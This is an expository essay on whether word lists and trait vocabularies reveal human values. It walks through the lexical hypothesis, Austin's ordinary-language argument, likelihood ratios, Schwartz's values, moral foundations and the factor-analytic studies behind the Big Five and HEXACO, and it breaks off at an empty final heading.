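# Can the vocabulary of human languages serve as evidence about human values?

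## What a vocabulary could show about values

A language's vocabulary records what its speakers have found reason to name. Psychologists, linguists and philosophers have used it as evidence about human values, meaning what people consider important and what they admire or condemn in one another. The best-known version of this idea is the lexical hypothesis in personality psychology, which holds that a community's language comes to have names for the differences between people that matter to it, and single words for the most important ones. Other researchers have collected value words from dictionaries, counted moral words in books and speeches, or compared the value terms of different languages. The question now has practical relevance for language models. In pretraining, the first stage of building one, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing,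 so its training material includes whatever evidence about values words contain.

Evidence from vocabulary can come from a lexicon, the stock of words in a language as a dictionary lists it, or from a corpus, a collection of texts or recorded speech. A word that hardly anyone has used for a century still has a full entry in the lexicon but rarely appears in a corpus of recent speech.

Most psychologists define a value as a goal or standard that a person holds important across situations and uses to judge actions, people and outcomes. Security and independence fit the definition that Schwartz (1994) takes from the literature in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, but thirst and a preference for blue ties do not. Thirst passes once a person drinks, and a taste in ties doesn't give anyone a standard for judging other people.

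### What "people value" can mean

The claim that people value honesty may mean that they endorse it when asked. The evidence for this is self-report, usually from a questionnaire, and the answers depend a good deal on the question. Schwartz's *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* describes a popular four-item survey that sorts people into materialists and post-materialists by the goals they pick for their country. When researchers replaced "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs item yielded more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item yielded more when inflation was high. People can also give the same answer for different reasons. A person who picks free speech as the country's most important goal may be tolerant and open-minded, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that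 fears the government.

The claim may instead be about what people favour in their choices. Economists traditionally take this approach, inferring preferences from behaviour. But one act usually serves several values at once. In Schwartz's example, a person who goes to church may be sacrificing some pleasure and independence to express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence. An observer who sees only that the person attends cannot tell which of those four values motivated them.

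Stated values and preferences over choices are loosely related. In *One and the same?*, Scharfbillig, Cieciuch and Davidov (2024) gave 212 people in Poland and 127 students in Germany a values questionnaire and a survey of economic preferences such as altruism, trust and willingness to take risks. Several predicted links appeared, such as one between valuing concern for others and a preference for altruism, but they were weak to moderate. The preference survey relied mostly on direct questions, with some hypothetical choices, so nobody had money at stake. Answers to two questionnaires filled in at one sitting tend to agree simply because of the shared method, and the gap between what people say and what they do when they have something to lose could well be larger.

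People's values can also mean what they would endorse on reflection, if they knew the relevant facts and had time to think. Imagine a father who says that obedience matters most in a child, rewards his daughter's curiosity in practice, and would rank honesty above both if he thought hard about the adult he hopes she will become. All three are in some sense his values. No instrument can directly measure what people would endorse on reflection, and the nearest evidence would be how they change their minds after learning more or hearing the other side. Answering a questionnaire may already involve a little reflection. In Schwartz's theory, as Steinert (2023) describes it in *Psychology and Value*, values usually operate in the background of everyday decisions, and reflection can make them explicit.

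We cannot tell from a word alone which of these it is evidence for. The people of a town could have many words for praising honesty and use them sincerely, yet still cheat each other.

### Kinds of lexical evidence

Arguments from words to values start from different facts about words, and the inferences are not equally good.

| Lexical fact | Example | What someone might infer |
|---|---|---|
| A word exists | English has the word "cruel" | Speakers notice cruelty and care about it |
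| A word has many near-synonyms (synonym density) | "Honest" has "truthful", "sincere", "candid" and "frank" for neighbours | Honesty matters more than a quality with only one word |
| People apply a word together with certain others | Raters who call an acquaintance "kind" also tend to call that person "helpful" | Speakers see the two as sides of one broader quality |
| People use a word often (word frequency) | A newspaper that prints "freedom" twice as often per million words as its rival | Its writers care more about freedom |
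| A word recurs across languages (ubiquity) | A sample of unrelated languages, nearly all with a word for lying | Concern about lying is common to humanity |

A dictionary can show that a word exists or has many synonyms, and dictionaries of different languages can show whether it recurs across them. Measuring how often a word is used requires a corpus. To find out which words go together, a researcher needs either a corpus or people to rate themselves or their acquaintances on a long list of trait words, such as "honest" or "lazy". These facts also change at different speeds, since a word's frequency can double in a week of news but a word may take generations to enter or leave common use.

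A count of words also doesn't show whether speakers approve of what the words describe. English speakers have "cruel" because they condemn cruelty, and they can call the same man's handling of money "thrifty" or "miserly". To infer a value from a word, a researcher has to know whether speakers use it to praise or to condemn.

### Austin's case for trusting words

J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956) gives the classic argument for trusting a stock of words. Austin, an Oxford philosopher, was defending his practice of approaching philosophical problems by asking what we would say in a given situation, and why. He wrote that our common stock of words embodies "all the distinctions men have found worth drawing" over many generations. Because those distinctions have survived a long test against rivals, he argued, they are likely to be more numerous, sounder and, in ordinary practical matters,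 more subtle than any a philosopher thinks up in an afternoon.

His best illustration involves two donkeys, yours and mine, that graze in the same field. I take a dislike to mine and decide to shoot it. If I aim carefully at a donkey, shoot it and then find that it was yours, I have shot your donkey by mistake. If I aim at mine and yours moves into the line of fire, I have shot it by accident. Most people would treat the two phrases as interchangeable until they hear the stories, and after that they agree on which is which. The distinction was already in the language, and it is useful because a speaker admits to a different failing with each excuse.

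This argument is about distinctions, and a conclusion about values needs a further step. People may find a distinction worth drawing because they prize what it picks out, or because they fear it, trade in it, gossip about it or need it to get out of trouble. Austin's own example shows where values appear. "Inadvertently" is a good enough excuse for treading on a snail, but not for treading on a baby, even if it is true. Since the word is the same in both cases, the standard of care shows only in what listeners will accept, which no dictionary entry for "inadvertently" records.

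Austin also set limits to his method. Ordinary language "has no claim to be the last word", he wrote, though he called it the first. The experience stored in it is mostly practical and doesn't come from microscopes or later scientific instruments. It also picks up superstition, error and fantasy, which sometimes survive. He thought the method worked best where everyday language is rich, as it is for excuses, and poorly for a subject like time. A vocabulary could therefore be good evidence about how people assign blame but poor evidence about what they think they owe to strangers or the distant future, because people have had less occasion to sort out those matters in everyday talk.

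Austin also explains why some words are missing. Speakers don't mark the normal case. When a man sits down in his chair in the usual way, they don't say he did it "intentionally" or "unintentionally", because either adverb would suggest that something odd had happened. English speakers use "inadvertently" but have no use for "advertently". Austin adds that people need special reasons to coin a word when they can combine existing ones to do the job. So a standard that everybody meets and nobody questions may have few words of its own, and that gap would not show that people are indifferent to the standard.

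The usual objection to this kind of philosophy draws on Paul Grice, who held that what we find appropriate to say depends partly on the demands of cooperating with our listener, so it is not a simple guide to the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin* (2012) replies that Austin distinguished false or nonsensical remarks from merely inappropriate ones, and regarded the study of language as only a preliminary to theory. The objection has more force against anyone who counts words. A corpus consists entirely of things people thought worth saying to somebody, so a low count may mean either that they didn't care about something or that they expected their listeners to know it already.

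### The likelihood ratio

These doubts all have the same form: the lexical fact might have come about even if people did not hold the value. The likelihood ratio makes that precise. Let *H* be the claim that a community values X, and let *E* be a lexical fact, such as the existence of a word for X. Then

likelihood ratio = P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*)

The top of the fraction is the probability of the lexical fact if the community values X, and the bottom is its probability if the community does not. By Bayes' rule, the odds on *H* after learning *E* equal the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

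Suppose a community that values hospitality has a 0.9 chance of having a single word for it, and a community that does not has a 0.8 chance, since both have hosts and guests to talk about. The ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a community values hospitality should raise that only to about 53 per cent on learning that it has the word. If communities indifferent to hospitality had only a 0.1 chance of having the word, the ratio would be 9, and the same person should move from 50 to 90 per cent.

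The 0.9, the probability that people who value something have a word for it, never changed. It is usually easy to explain why they would have the word, but the explanation can be correct while the word is almost worthless as evidence of their values. The harder task is estimating how likely they would be to have the word even if they didn't value the thing. That requires considering what else might have produced the word, such as commerce, law, religious teaching, a neighbouring language, or people's encounters with the thing.

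On the same figures, a missing word can be more informative than a present one. In the weak case, a community that values hospitality lacks the word with probability 0.1, and an indifferent one lacks it with probability 0.2. Finding no word therefore halves the odds that the community values hospitality, a bigger shift than finding one would produce. This depends on the 0.1 being right, and Austin's point about unmarked normal cases is a reason to doubt it. If people often leave their most settled standards unnamed, a community that values hospitality is more likely to lack the word, and its absence is weaker evidence of indifference.

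The ratio also depends on what exactly *H* claims. "These people value honesty" and "these people value honesty more than their neighbours do" have different alternatives, and a word that every language has does not support the second claim. A researcher also cannot simply multiply the ratios for several lexical facts, because the facts may share a cause. If people discuss a topic constantly, that alone may produce both synonyms and a high word frequency, which would make the two facts closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

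To get a defensible denominator, researchers need people whose values someone has measured by other means. They mostly use two inventories for this.

### Two inventories of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz derived ten basic values from what he took to be universal requirements of human life: the needs of individual organisms, the coordination of social interaction, and the survival of groups. He arranged them in a circle, with values that share a motivation next to each other and conflicting values opposite. In order around the circle, they are self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success by social standards), power (status and control over people and resources), security (safety and stability), conformity (restraint of impulses that might upset others), tradition (respect for inherited customs), benevolence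 (the welfare of people one is close to) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), which is next to self-direction. Conformity and tradition share one wedge, with tradition on the outside. Two oppositions summarise the circle. One is openness to change against conservation, and the other is self-enhancement against self-transcendence, since someone pursuing personal success will often have less to give to others who need help. Schwartz's survey asks people to rate 56 specific values as guiding principles in their lives, from 7 (of supreme importance) down to −1 (opposed to my values). By 1994 he had answers from 25,863 people in 44 countries, though 83 of the 97 samples consisted of school teachers or university students, and he noted that the test covered only contemporary literate cultures. *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, a later paper by Schwartz, Cieciuch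 and colleagues, divides the same circle into 19 narrower values.

The ten values did not come from a dictionary, so they offer a partly independent check on methods that start from one. But Schwartz holds that groups put their needs into the language of specific values so that people can communicate about them, and his survey consists of nouns and adjectives with short glosses, so respondents are still reacting to words. Later questionnaires partly avoid this problem by describing a person's goals and having respondents answer "how much like you is this person?" Sheppard, Bizumic and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, reviewed 233 publications and judged a 21-item questionnaire of this kind acceptable, with partial evidence that its scores mean the same thing in different cultures. They still advise against comparing average levels between cultures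 on nearly all the measures they examined.

Moral foundations theory covers only the concerns behind judgments of right and wrong. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) proposes that evolution prepared people to learn several kinds of moral concern, which each culture then develops in its own way. The original five are care (against harm), fairness (against cheating), loyalty (against betrayal), authority (against subversion) and sanctity (against degradation). Each addresses an old problem of social life. Care, for instance, goes back to the long dependence of human children, and today a photograph of a baby seal can trigger it. The theory describes what people moralise and does not address whether they are right to.

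In their work on moral foundations theory, Graham and colleagues also argue that people everywhere develop terms such as "kind" and "cruel" as they gossip about what others have done, and that some cultures elaborate the virtues of care far more than others. That would make moral words a product of the foundations, and it helps explain the appeal of moral dictionaries, which are lists of words assigned to moral categories for scoring texts. But the theory also holds that nobody can work out the number or shape of the foundations from a single culture's morality, which is a reason for caution with a list built in one language.

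The researchers who proposed the moral foundations expected to revise their list. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, drew on 25 populations and split fairness into equality, a concern for equal treatment and equal shares, and proportionality, a concern that rewards match contributions, which makes six foundations. One reason for the change was that a short form of the first questionnaire had failed a test of comparability across 27 countries, and its scales for care and fairness were especially unreliable in most of the less Western populations. Agreement with scores from the older questionnaire is therefore weaker evidence for a word count's validity outside the West than within it.

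## How trait words became models of personality

Personality psychologists have relied on vocabulary more heavily than anyone else. They needed a list of the differences between people that did not come from their own theories, and dictionaries already contained thousands of words for those differences.

The idea dates from the nineteenth century. In 1884 the English scientist Francis Galton sampled pages of Roget's *Thesaurus* and estimated that it held a thousand words for character, each with its own shade of meaning but overlapping with others. The German philosopher Ludwig Klages later estimated that German had about 4,000 words for inner states. *Lexical Studies of Indigenous Personality Factors* (Saucier and Goldberg, 2001) credits Klages with an early statement of the rationale for the idea and traces his influence on Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert, the American psychologists whose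 1936 list became the starting point for work in English.

Later psychologists turned the rationale into a hypothesis, in stronger and weaker versions. *A social science trust taxonomy with emergent vectors and symmetry* quotes the strongest, Raymond Cattell's claim that all aspects of personality that "are or have been of importance, interest, or utility" are already in the language. Warren Norman shared the basic premise that words for an attribute appear when people find it worth noticing and survive through frequent use. *A Lexical Approach to Identifying Dimensions of Organizational Culture* quotes Lewis Goldberg's narrower version, that the differences "most significant in daily transactions of persons with each other" will eventually enter the language.

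A single important trait without a word would refute Cattell's version. Goldberg could answer that the trait matters little in daily dealings, or that the word has not been coined yet. But none of these versions implies that unimportant differences lack words, so English could have a word for every important trait and thousands more for trivial ones. The versions therefore imply a high numerator in the likelihood ratio but leave the denominator open.

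Saucier and Goldberg, who did much of the later research, set out eight premises. One is that trait words describe phenotypes, a person's observable characteristics, rather than their underlying causes. A vocabulary can therefore provide a framework for describing people without explaining why they are as they are. Two others are that important attributes enter the language, and that how strongly an attribute is represented there has "some correspondence" with its importance. An attribute is more strongly represented when more languages have words for it, or when a single language has more synonyms for it.

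Three of the premises justify the method. First, psychologists can write endless questionnaire sentences, but a language has a limited number of single words for personality, so researchers can argue that a sample of them is representative. Second, people describe personality mostly with adjectives, or whatever words do an adjective's job in their language. Third, single words yield much the same structure as longer phrases, because a person who ticks "courageous" is in effect agreeing with "I am typically courageous".

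Saucier and Goldberg also defend the use of everyday concepts in a science. They argue that physicists can ignore ordinary words for atoms because atoms, unlike people, don't talk to each other. Their remaining premise is that the most important dimensions are those that recur across samples, methods and languages. That rule is sensible for a general science of personality, but it would be a poor one for values, because a quality that one society prizes above all others would rank low if no other society had a name for it.

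### From the dictionary to the factors

*The Questionnaire Big Six in 26 Nations* (Thalmayer and Saucier, 2014) describes the procedure in four steps. Researchers have to make judgments at every step as they extract all the personality terms from a dictionary, cut them to a manageable number, ask people to rate someone on each, and use factor analysis to find which terms go together.

Lexicographers make the first selection when they choose what goes into the dictionary. De Raad, Volungevičienė and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel structure of the combined English, Dutch, and Polish personality type-nouns*, point out that lexicographers tend to leave out slang and words they consider improper, many of which are nouns for people. Researchers then decide which kinds of word to extract, and most have taken only adjectives. In Swahili, that would leave out most of the 2,836 personality terms, because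 only about 7 per cent are adjectives, while 53 per cent are nouns and 40 per cent are verbs.

Allport and Odbert extracted 17,953 terms from a dictionary of about 400,000 words and sorted them into four groups. They counted 4,504 terms for stable traits such as "sociable", 4,541 for passing states such as "frantic", 5,226 for social evaluations such as "worthy", and 3,682 left over. Three other people also tried the sorting, but they agreed only about 47 per cent of the time, and Allport and Odbert published Odbert's version.

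Boyle recounts in *Critique of the five-factor model of personality* that more than 4,000 trait words were then reduced to some 35 clusters of synonyms in Cattell's line of work. Early researchers had too little computing power to analyse the full list. Another psychologist, Donald Fiske, used only 22 of Cattell's 35 scales and simplified their wording, so that a scale running from "sophisticated, intelligent, assertive" to "simple, stupid, submissive" became "assertive" against "submissive". Cattell's model had 16 factors, while Fiske found five.

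In 1967, Norman's team went back to the dictionary and extracted 18,125 terms. They threw out pure evaluations and physical and medical terms, and identified about 2,800 words for stable traits. Goldberg dropped the rarest words and those least like traits, which left 1,710, and later worked with 540. Saucier and Goldberg eventually analysed the 435 most familiar adjectives, a number equal to about 2.4% of the terms Norman's team had extracted.

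The words that psychologists left out of their lists matter to anyone looking for values. *What Makes a Good Structural Model of Personality?* (Saucier and Srivastava, 2012) reports that Allport thought the more evaluative or "censorial" a term was, the less useful it was to psychologists. He defined character as "personality evaluated" and considered the ethical standpoint unnecessary. Social evaluations were the largest of his and Odbert's four groups of terms, and they include the words speakers use to praise and condemn one another most openly. When Saucier put evaluative and physical terms back into an English list, two more factors appeared, one for attractiveness and one for words like "evil" and "vicious".

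Small panels make most of these choices. Two judges picked 1,811 adjectives from a Polish dictionary, and ten judges classified them. In Korea, four judges cut about 1,000 terms to 785, and 125 students then rated how often people use each one. Word lists also become dated. For *Don't Pull Any Old Personality Taxonomy From the Shelf*, Karl and Fischer (2026) asked 317 students for words they would use to describe people high or low on each of five traits. The resulting 671 words overlapped by only 19.75 per cent with a selection from Goldberg's 1,710. Some of the mismatch must come from the difference in method, since Goldberg's words came from a dictionary and the students were answering a prompt.

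The raters, usually university students, then score themselves or an acquaintance on every word. Before the analysis, researchers usually rescale each rater's answers to the same average and spread. This removes the effect of a habit of agreeing with everything, but it may also remove real differences between people. The choice to rescale can decide the result, as in one Turkish study where the expected five factors appeared in the rescaled ratings but not in the raw ones.

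### Why synonyms make a factor look large

Factor analysis starts from the correlations between words across the people rated, such as the one between "kind" and "helpful", and a factor summarises a whole group of words that correlate. In the commonest version of the method, each word contributes one unit of variation, and the size of a factor is the number of units it accounts for. For *k* words that all correlate with one another at *r*,

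size of the first factor = 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*

The 1 is a word's correlation with itself, and (*k* − 1)*r* is the sum of its correlations with the other words. With *r* = 0.5, four words give a factor of size 2.5, and ten words give 5.5.

Suppose a list contains ten words for honesty and four for punctuality. Within each group the words correlate at 0.5, and across the groups they don't correlate at all. The honesty factor has size 5.5 and accounts for 39 per cent of the variation in the list, and the punctuality factor has size 2.5 and accounts for 18 per cent. A researcher then deletes six of the honesty words as redundant. Both factors now have size 2.5 and account for 31 per cent each, although the people being described haven't changed. If the researcher had kept only one honesty word, it would have formed a factor of size 1. A common rule of thumb is to discard factors of that size or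 smaller, which would have left the model without an honesty factor.

The size of a factor also depends on how close the synonyms are. Four words that correlate at 0.9 and ten that correlate at 0.3 each produce a factor of size 3.7, so size alone does not distinguish a few near-duplicates from a broad group of loosely related words.

Researchers differ in how they treat synonyms. The team that studied Hebrew removed them, cutting 326 terms to 252, while one Turkish study merged 474 adjectives into 358 clusters. But under the lexical hypothesis, the number of synonyms for an attribute is evidence of its importance. Saucier and Srivastava write that an attribute with multiple terms will probably appear as a factor, and they treat having many words for a distinction as a sign that people find it useful. If they are right, deleting synonyms discards information. Keeping them, however, helps make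 a factor large, so its size cannot independently confirm that the attribute matters. Researchers need a separate test of whether important traits have more words.

Actual lists contain very different numbers of words for each trait. Karl and Fischer's selection from the older English list contains 116 words for conscientiousness and 22 for openness. If the words in each group correlated at 0.3, the formula would give sizes of 35.5 and 7.3.

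The analyst must also decide how many factors to keep. The *Big Two Supplemental Tables* list the factor sizes for Polish self-ratings as 9.41, 7.98, 4.47, 4.17, 3.23, 2.58 and 1.93, followed by smaller ones. The steepest drop comes after the second factor. These sizes give no reason to stop at five, since the drop from the fifth to the sixth equals the drop from the sixth to the seventh.

### Five factors, six factors or two

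The best-known result of this work is the Big Five. Its factors are extraversion (sociable and assertive), agreeableness (warm and gentle), conscientiousness (orderly and hard-working), emotional stability (calm rather than anxious or irritable) and intellect, which some questionnaires replace with openness to experience. Goldberg found them repeatedly in English. In a German study, over 400 adults rated themselves on 430 adjectives, and the five resulting factors had an average correlation of more than 0.70 with their American counterparts.

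The Big Five fit other languages less well. Zhou, Saucier and colleagues (2009) report that researchers had readily found the five factors in only seven of the 15 languages studied. In Italian and Hungarian, agreeableness split into two factors, and no intellect factor appeared among the first five. *Cross-Culturally Recurrent Personality Factors* (2005) reports that only conscientiousness held up well across six European studies.

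Intellect or openness is the most troublesome of the Big Five factors. Saucier and Srivastava cite research finding that English acquired its words for openness later than its words for the other four, many of them in the mid-nineteenth century. They also cite the suggestion that in a traditional society with few options, differences in openness may matter too little in daily life for people to develop words for them. That would fit the lexical hypothesis, and it would also mean that the Big Five partly reflect the concerns of modern Western societies. Saucier and Srivastava suspect that another model might have become standard if the first studies had been in French, Korean and Filipino instead of English, Dutch and German.

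The main rival to the Big Five is HEXACO, a six-factor model that Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee developed from studies in several languages. Zhou and colleagues trace the six-factor structure to eight studies in seven languages. The name stands for honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. Honesty-humility contrasts people described as sincere, loyal and modest with those described as sly, greedy or pretentious. The model also moves quick temper from emotional stability to the low end of agreeableness. *Age of Acquisition of Personality Terms* (2022) points out that honesty is peripheral in the Big Five, where it falls between agreeableness and conscientiousness, but belongs to one of the broad factors in HEXACO. Its peripheral place in the Big Five therefore doesn't show that English speakers care little about honesty.

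De Raad, Barelds and colleagues (2010), in *Only Three Factors of Personality Description Are Fully Replicable Across Languages*, tested how many factors recur across languages. They took 14 lexical studies and extracted every solution from one factor to six, 294 factors in all. They compared all 91 pairs of studies, using the words each pair had in common. For each comparison, they rotated one solution to match the other as closely as possible and calculated a congruence coefficient, which is 1 when the words have the same pattern of weights in both. They concluded that solutions with three factors replicate on average and solutions with more do not. The three factors are broad forms of extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness.

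Ashton and Lee disputed how De Raad's team had interpreted the coefficients, its inclusion of one study, and how it had distinguished agreeableness from honesty-humility in three languages. De Raad's team replied in *Only three personality factors are fully replicable across languages* (2010) that none of this changed the conclusion. Saucier and Srivastava think that Ashton and Lee were probably right about the labels for those two factors, which affected the six-factor estimates, but that correcting them would be unlikely to change the conclusion about the larger models. They also note that the 14 studies included no African language and very few Asian ones.

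Saucier, Thalmayer and colleagues (2014), in *A Basic Bivariate Structure of Personality Attributes Evident Across Nine Languages*, judged that none of the structures De Raad's team had compared reached a truly acceptable level of agreement, and that none did better than the two-factor ones. They studied a wider range of languages: Chinese, Korean, Filipino, Turkish, Greek, Polish, Hungarian, Maa (the language of the Maasai) and Supyire Senoufo, a language of West Africa. Most of the Maasai and Senoufo participants could not read, so an interviewer read the words aloud to them.

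For each language, the team extracted two factors and listed the 50 words that best marked each. Translators had used 680 different English terms for these 900 words, and 20 of the terms appeared in at least five languages. Of those 20, 17 belonged to the same factor in every language where they appeared, and 112 of the 117 appearances of the 20 terms fitted the pattern. One factor, social self-regulation, covers qualities such as honest, kind, generous and obedient. The other, dynamism, contrasts active and brave people with timid and weak ones.

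The agreement is impressive for such different communities, but it covers only a very coarse division and depends on English translations. Among the strongest markers of dynamism in Maa were words for wealth, health, poverty and bewitchment, which few Europeans would call personality traits. When Saucier and colleagues extracted between three and seven factors, the two African languages did not agree strongly with each other or with the other languages. De Raad's three factors may therefore be less universal than the title of his paper suggests.

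When researchers extract only one factor, it separates desirable qualities from undesirable ones in every language where they have reported the result. So the broadest and most consistent distinction in trait vocabulary is between approval and disapproval, even though most researchers first removed the most evaluative words.

### Do the factors describe people or beliefs about people?

In *Personality psychology*, the psychologist Jana Uher (2013) argues that her field confuses two subjects. The lexical hypothesis concerns both a stock of words, with the ideas they encode, and the phenomena those words refer to. Personality psychologists have largely studied the words and neglected the phenomena. In her view, they have therefore systematised everyday beliefs about people, and their explanations are circular. Suppose a psychologist says that Anna talks to everyone at parties because she is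 extraverted. The evidence for her extraversion is that people rate her as talkative and sociable, so the explanation only restates the behaviour it was meant to explain.

*Observer Bias* (2014) similarly objects when researchers present factors drawn from word lists as the biological core of individual differences. It accepts that these factors may be an interesting product of how people think and talk.

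Defenders can accept part of this. Saucier and Goldberg's first premise limits trait words to description, and they deny that the lexical approach is a theory of traits. The charge of circularity applies to those who go further, such as proponents of Five Factor Theory, who hold that answers to questionnaires reveal biologically driven dispositions. Some years before Uher wrote, Ashton and Lee had answered a related criticism from the psychologist Daniel Cervone. In *Between- and within-person structures of personality* (2005), they argued that how one individual's behaviour fluctuates has no bearing on a model of differences between individuals. Talkative people can be bolder on average than quiet people even if Anna is no bolder on her talkative days than on her quiet ones.

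That reply supports using the factors to summarize differences, but it doesn't show that they cause anything. A better answer to the charge that they are mere beliefs is that ratings track something real about the person. Saucier and Srivastava report that the extreme view that perceivers construct trait descriptions arbitrarily failed empirically, and Saucier and Goldberg add that genes appear to have a considerable influence on each of the five factors. Even so, *Personality Reported* argues that shared meanings and evaluations could make trait scores stable and useful for prediction even if the scores don't directly reveal a person's dispositions. Uher's objection to causal claims therefore still holds, but it doesn't rule out using the factors as descriptions.

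The objection is also much weaker for someone who wants to learn about the speakers. If factor analysis recovers a community's everyday beliefs about people, it recovers the categories its members use to judge one another, and those are closer to their values than any biological disposition would be.

### Traits and values

Saucier and Srivastava present a functionalist view in which people describe others because they have decisions to make, such as whom to hire, whom to marry or whether they can safely criticise a colleague. Trait words therefore tend to be evaluative, and the dimensions behind them may correspond to the main questions people ask about each other's worth or usefulness. Social self-regulation would then roughly correspond to whether someone is safe to deal with, and dynamism to whether they are stimulating company.

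But a value is also a goal that a person holds, and trait words are a poor guide to goals because they record how people tell one another apart. A man whose colleagues call him lazy may admire hard work and wish he did more of it. A woman known as generous may give mainly to raise her standing, which in Schwartz's scheme would be closer to power than to benevolence. Some trait words, such as "ambitious", do refer to what a person wants, but a high rating shows only that she seems more ambitious than others, not whether she thinks ambition is a good thing.

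Factor analysis is also limited as a way of finding values because it only works with qualities on which people differ. If everyone in a village were equally honest, or raters gave everyone the same score, "honest" would correlate with nothing and drop out of the analysis. Something like this happened in the Maasai study, where each participant first described a person they thought highly of. The ratings of these people hardly varied on 13 terms, including "lazy" and "beast-like", so Saucier and colleagues had to remove those terms. The ratings most likely varied so little because almost nobody calls a person they admire lazy, and that is better evidence of what the Maasai participants valued than many of the correlations that stayed in.

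## Whether important traits have more words and more use

If Saucier and Goldberg are right, important attributes should have more synonyms. Joshua Wood, Gurven and Goldberg (2020) explain in *Ubiquitous Personality-Trait Concepts in 13 Diverse and Isolated Languages* that people should also use the words for an important attribute more often, and that those words should correlate more highly with other trait words. Researchers can test all three predictions within a single language. To measure importance without counting words, they have asked people to rate how much each trait matters.

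### Two studies with different results

In *Testing the lexical hypothesis* (2015), Dustin Wood tested all of these predictions on 498 common English adjectives for people. American participants rated how important each term was. According to Joshua Wood and colleagues, terms rated more important did not have more synonyms, and people did not use them more often, but they did correlate more highly with other terms and were more likely to load highly on the main factors.

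A defender of the hypothesis could reply that a vocabulary builds up over centuries, while the participants rated what matters today. English also has many synonyms for reasons unrelated to importance. Joshua Wood and colleagues attribute them partly to the Norman invasion of the eleventh century and the later influence of other European languages. English speakers can call someone "truthful", "honest" or "veracious", but the extra words aren't evidence that they came to value truth more. If old borrowings and old priorities explain the negative result, the hypothesis may still be right about how words arise, but a count of synonyms would reveal little about the language's current speakers.

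An earlier German study found the opposite about how often words are used. In *What Types of Terms Do People Use When Describing an Individual's Personality?*, Leising, Scharloth and colleagues (2014) asked participants to describe people they knew and collected 624 adjectives. Other people then rated the adjectives for importance and for other properties, such as how desirable and how easy to observe each trait is. They found that participants had used the more important terms more often, and that these terms were also more frequent in a corpus of close to 500 million words of online communication. Dustin Wood was one of the four researchers on this study too, so the conflicting results do not come from opposing groups of researchers. The German finding concerns only use, so it does not support the prediction that more important traits have more synonyms.

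### Why the results on frequency differ

The two studies used different kinds of word list. Dustin Wood took his words from 500 of the most familiar English descriptors, which Saucier selected in *Effects of Variable Selection on the Factor Structure of Person Descriptors* (1997), so rare words were left out. The German participants could write whatever came to mind, so their list probably contained more rare words. This matters because a correlation with frequency usually shrinks when the frequencies vary less. *Age of Acquisition of Personality Terms*, for example, gives a correlation of −0.59 between a word's frequency and the age at which children learn it among 18,000 English words of all kinds, but only −0.19 to −0.28 among a few hundred personality adjectives that psychologists had already selected.

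The measure of use also differed. *A folk-psychological ranking of personality facets* (Roivainen, 2016) cites Dustin Wood's study for frequencies from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, a general collection of speech and published writing. A plain count of "warm" in such a corpus includes its use for weather and soup. American children know that "warm" means medium hot by second grade but learn that it can mean kindly only by sixth, which suggests how different the two uses can be. The words the German participants gave don't have this problem, because each one described a person.

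Even when researchers count only phrases about people, such as "kind person" and "kind woman", the ranking of words depends on the noun. Condon and McDougald (2022), in *Frequency of use metrics for American English person descriptors*, measured how often 18,240 descriptors appear before each of five nouns. In books, the frequencies before "man" and before "woman" correlated at 0.96, but those before "person" correlated with them at only 0.34 and 0.37. These figures are unstable because most of the descriptors are rare, and an earlier study of personality adjectives put the two correlations with "person" at about 0.7. Still, a ranking that changes with the noun is not a firm basis for ranking what people care about.

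The rating tasks may also have measured different things. Dustin Wood wrote of a term's "relational impact", which suggests the effect of a trait on how others treat the person who has it. The German researchers' later work defines importance as how relevant it is to know that someone has the trait. A colleague's dull sense of humour might matter a lot under the first definition and very little under the second. The difference in language could matter too, but comparing the two studies can't isolate its effect because they also used different words, questions and corpora.

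### Importance follows praise and blame

Leising later helped repeat the German study with new participants. In *Properties of Person Descriptors in the Natural German Language* (Leistner, Hommel and colleagues, 2025), 187 people described themselves and four others, two they liked and two they didn't. This produced 876 usable descriptors, and about 15 people rated each one on each property. The raters judged "honest", "respectful" and "reliable" the most important, and "unique" and "unathletic" among the least.

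Importance depended more on how strongly a word praised or condemned than on whether it was positive. Its correlation with desirability was 0.34, but its correlation with the square of desirability was 0.55. Squaring removes the minus sign, so strongly negative words score as high as strongly positive ones. In the 2014 data the two correlations were further apart, at 0.07 and 0.63, so the greater use of important words in that data can't be explained simply by raters treating pleasant words as important.

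This pattern offers another explanation for the one prediction that held in English. Suppose two words are related only because each reflects the rater's overall opinion of the person. The correlation between the words is then the product of their correlations with that opinion. Two strongly evaluative words that each correlate with the opinion at 0.7 would correlate with each other at 0.49, while two nearly neutral words, at 0.2 each, would correlate at 0.04. Important words could therefore correlate highly with others just because they are evaluative. Leistner and colleagues warn more generally that a correlation between two items may come from shared evaluation, with no link between the behaviours they describe.

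*Which personality traits are real?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives some reason to take the warning seriously. It replaced abstract descriptions with specific statements drawn from people's own examples. For easy-goingness, these included watching television in the evening and not getting angry about politics. Answers to these statements correlated with one another at only about 0.06. Compassion and trust also showed only small general differences between people, although few would call either unimportant. The answers were still self-reports, and different examples might have raised the figures. The post has no ratings of importance, so it doesn't test the hypothesis directly, but it suggests that people can find a trait word useful even when the behaviours it covers are barely correlated.

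### What else makes a trait word frequent

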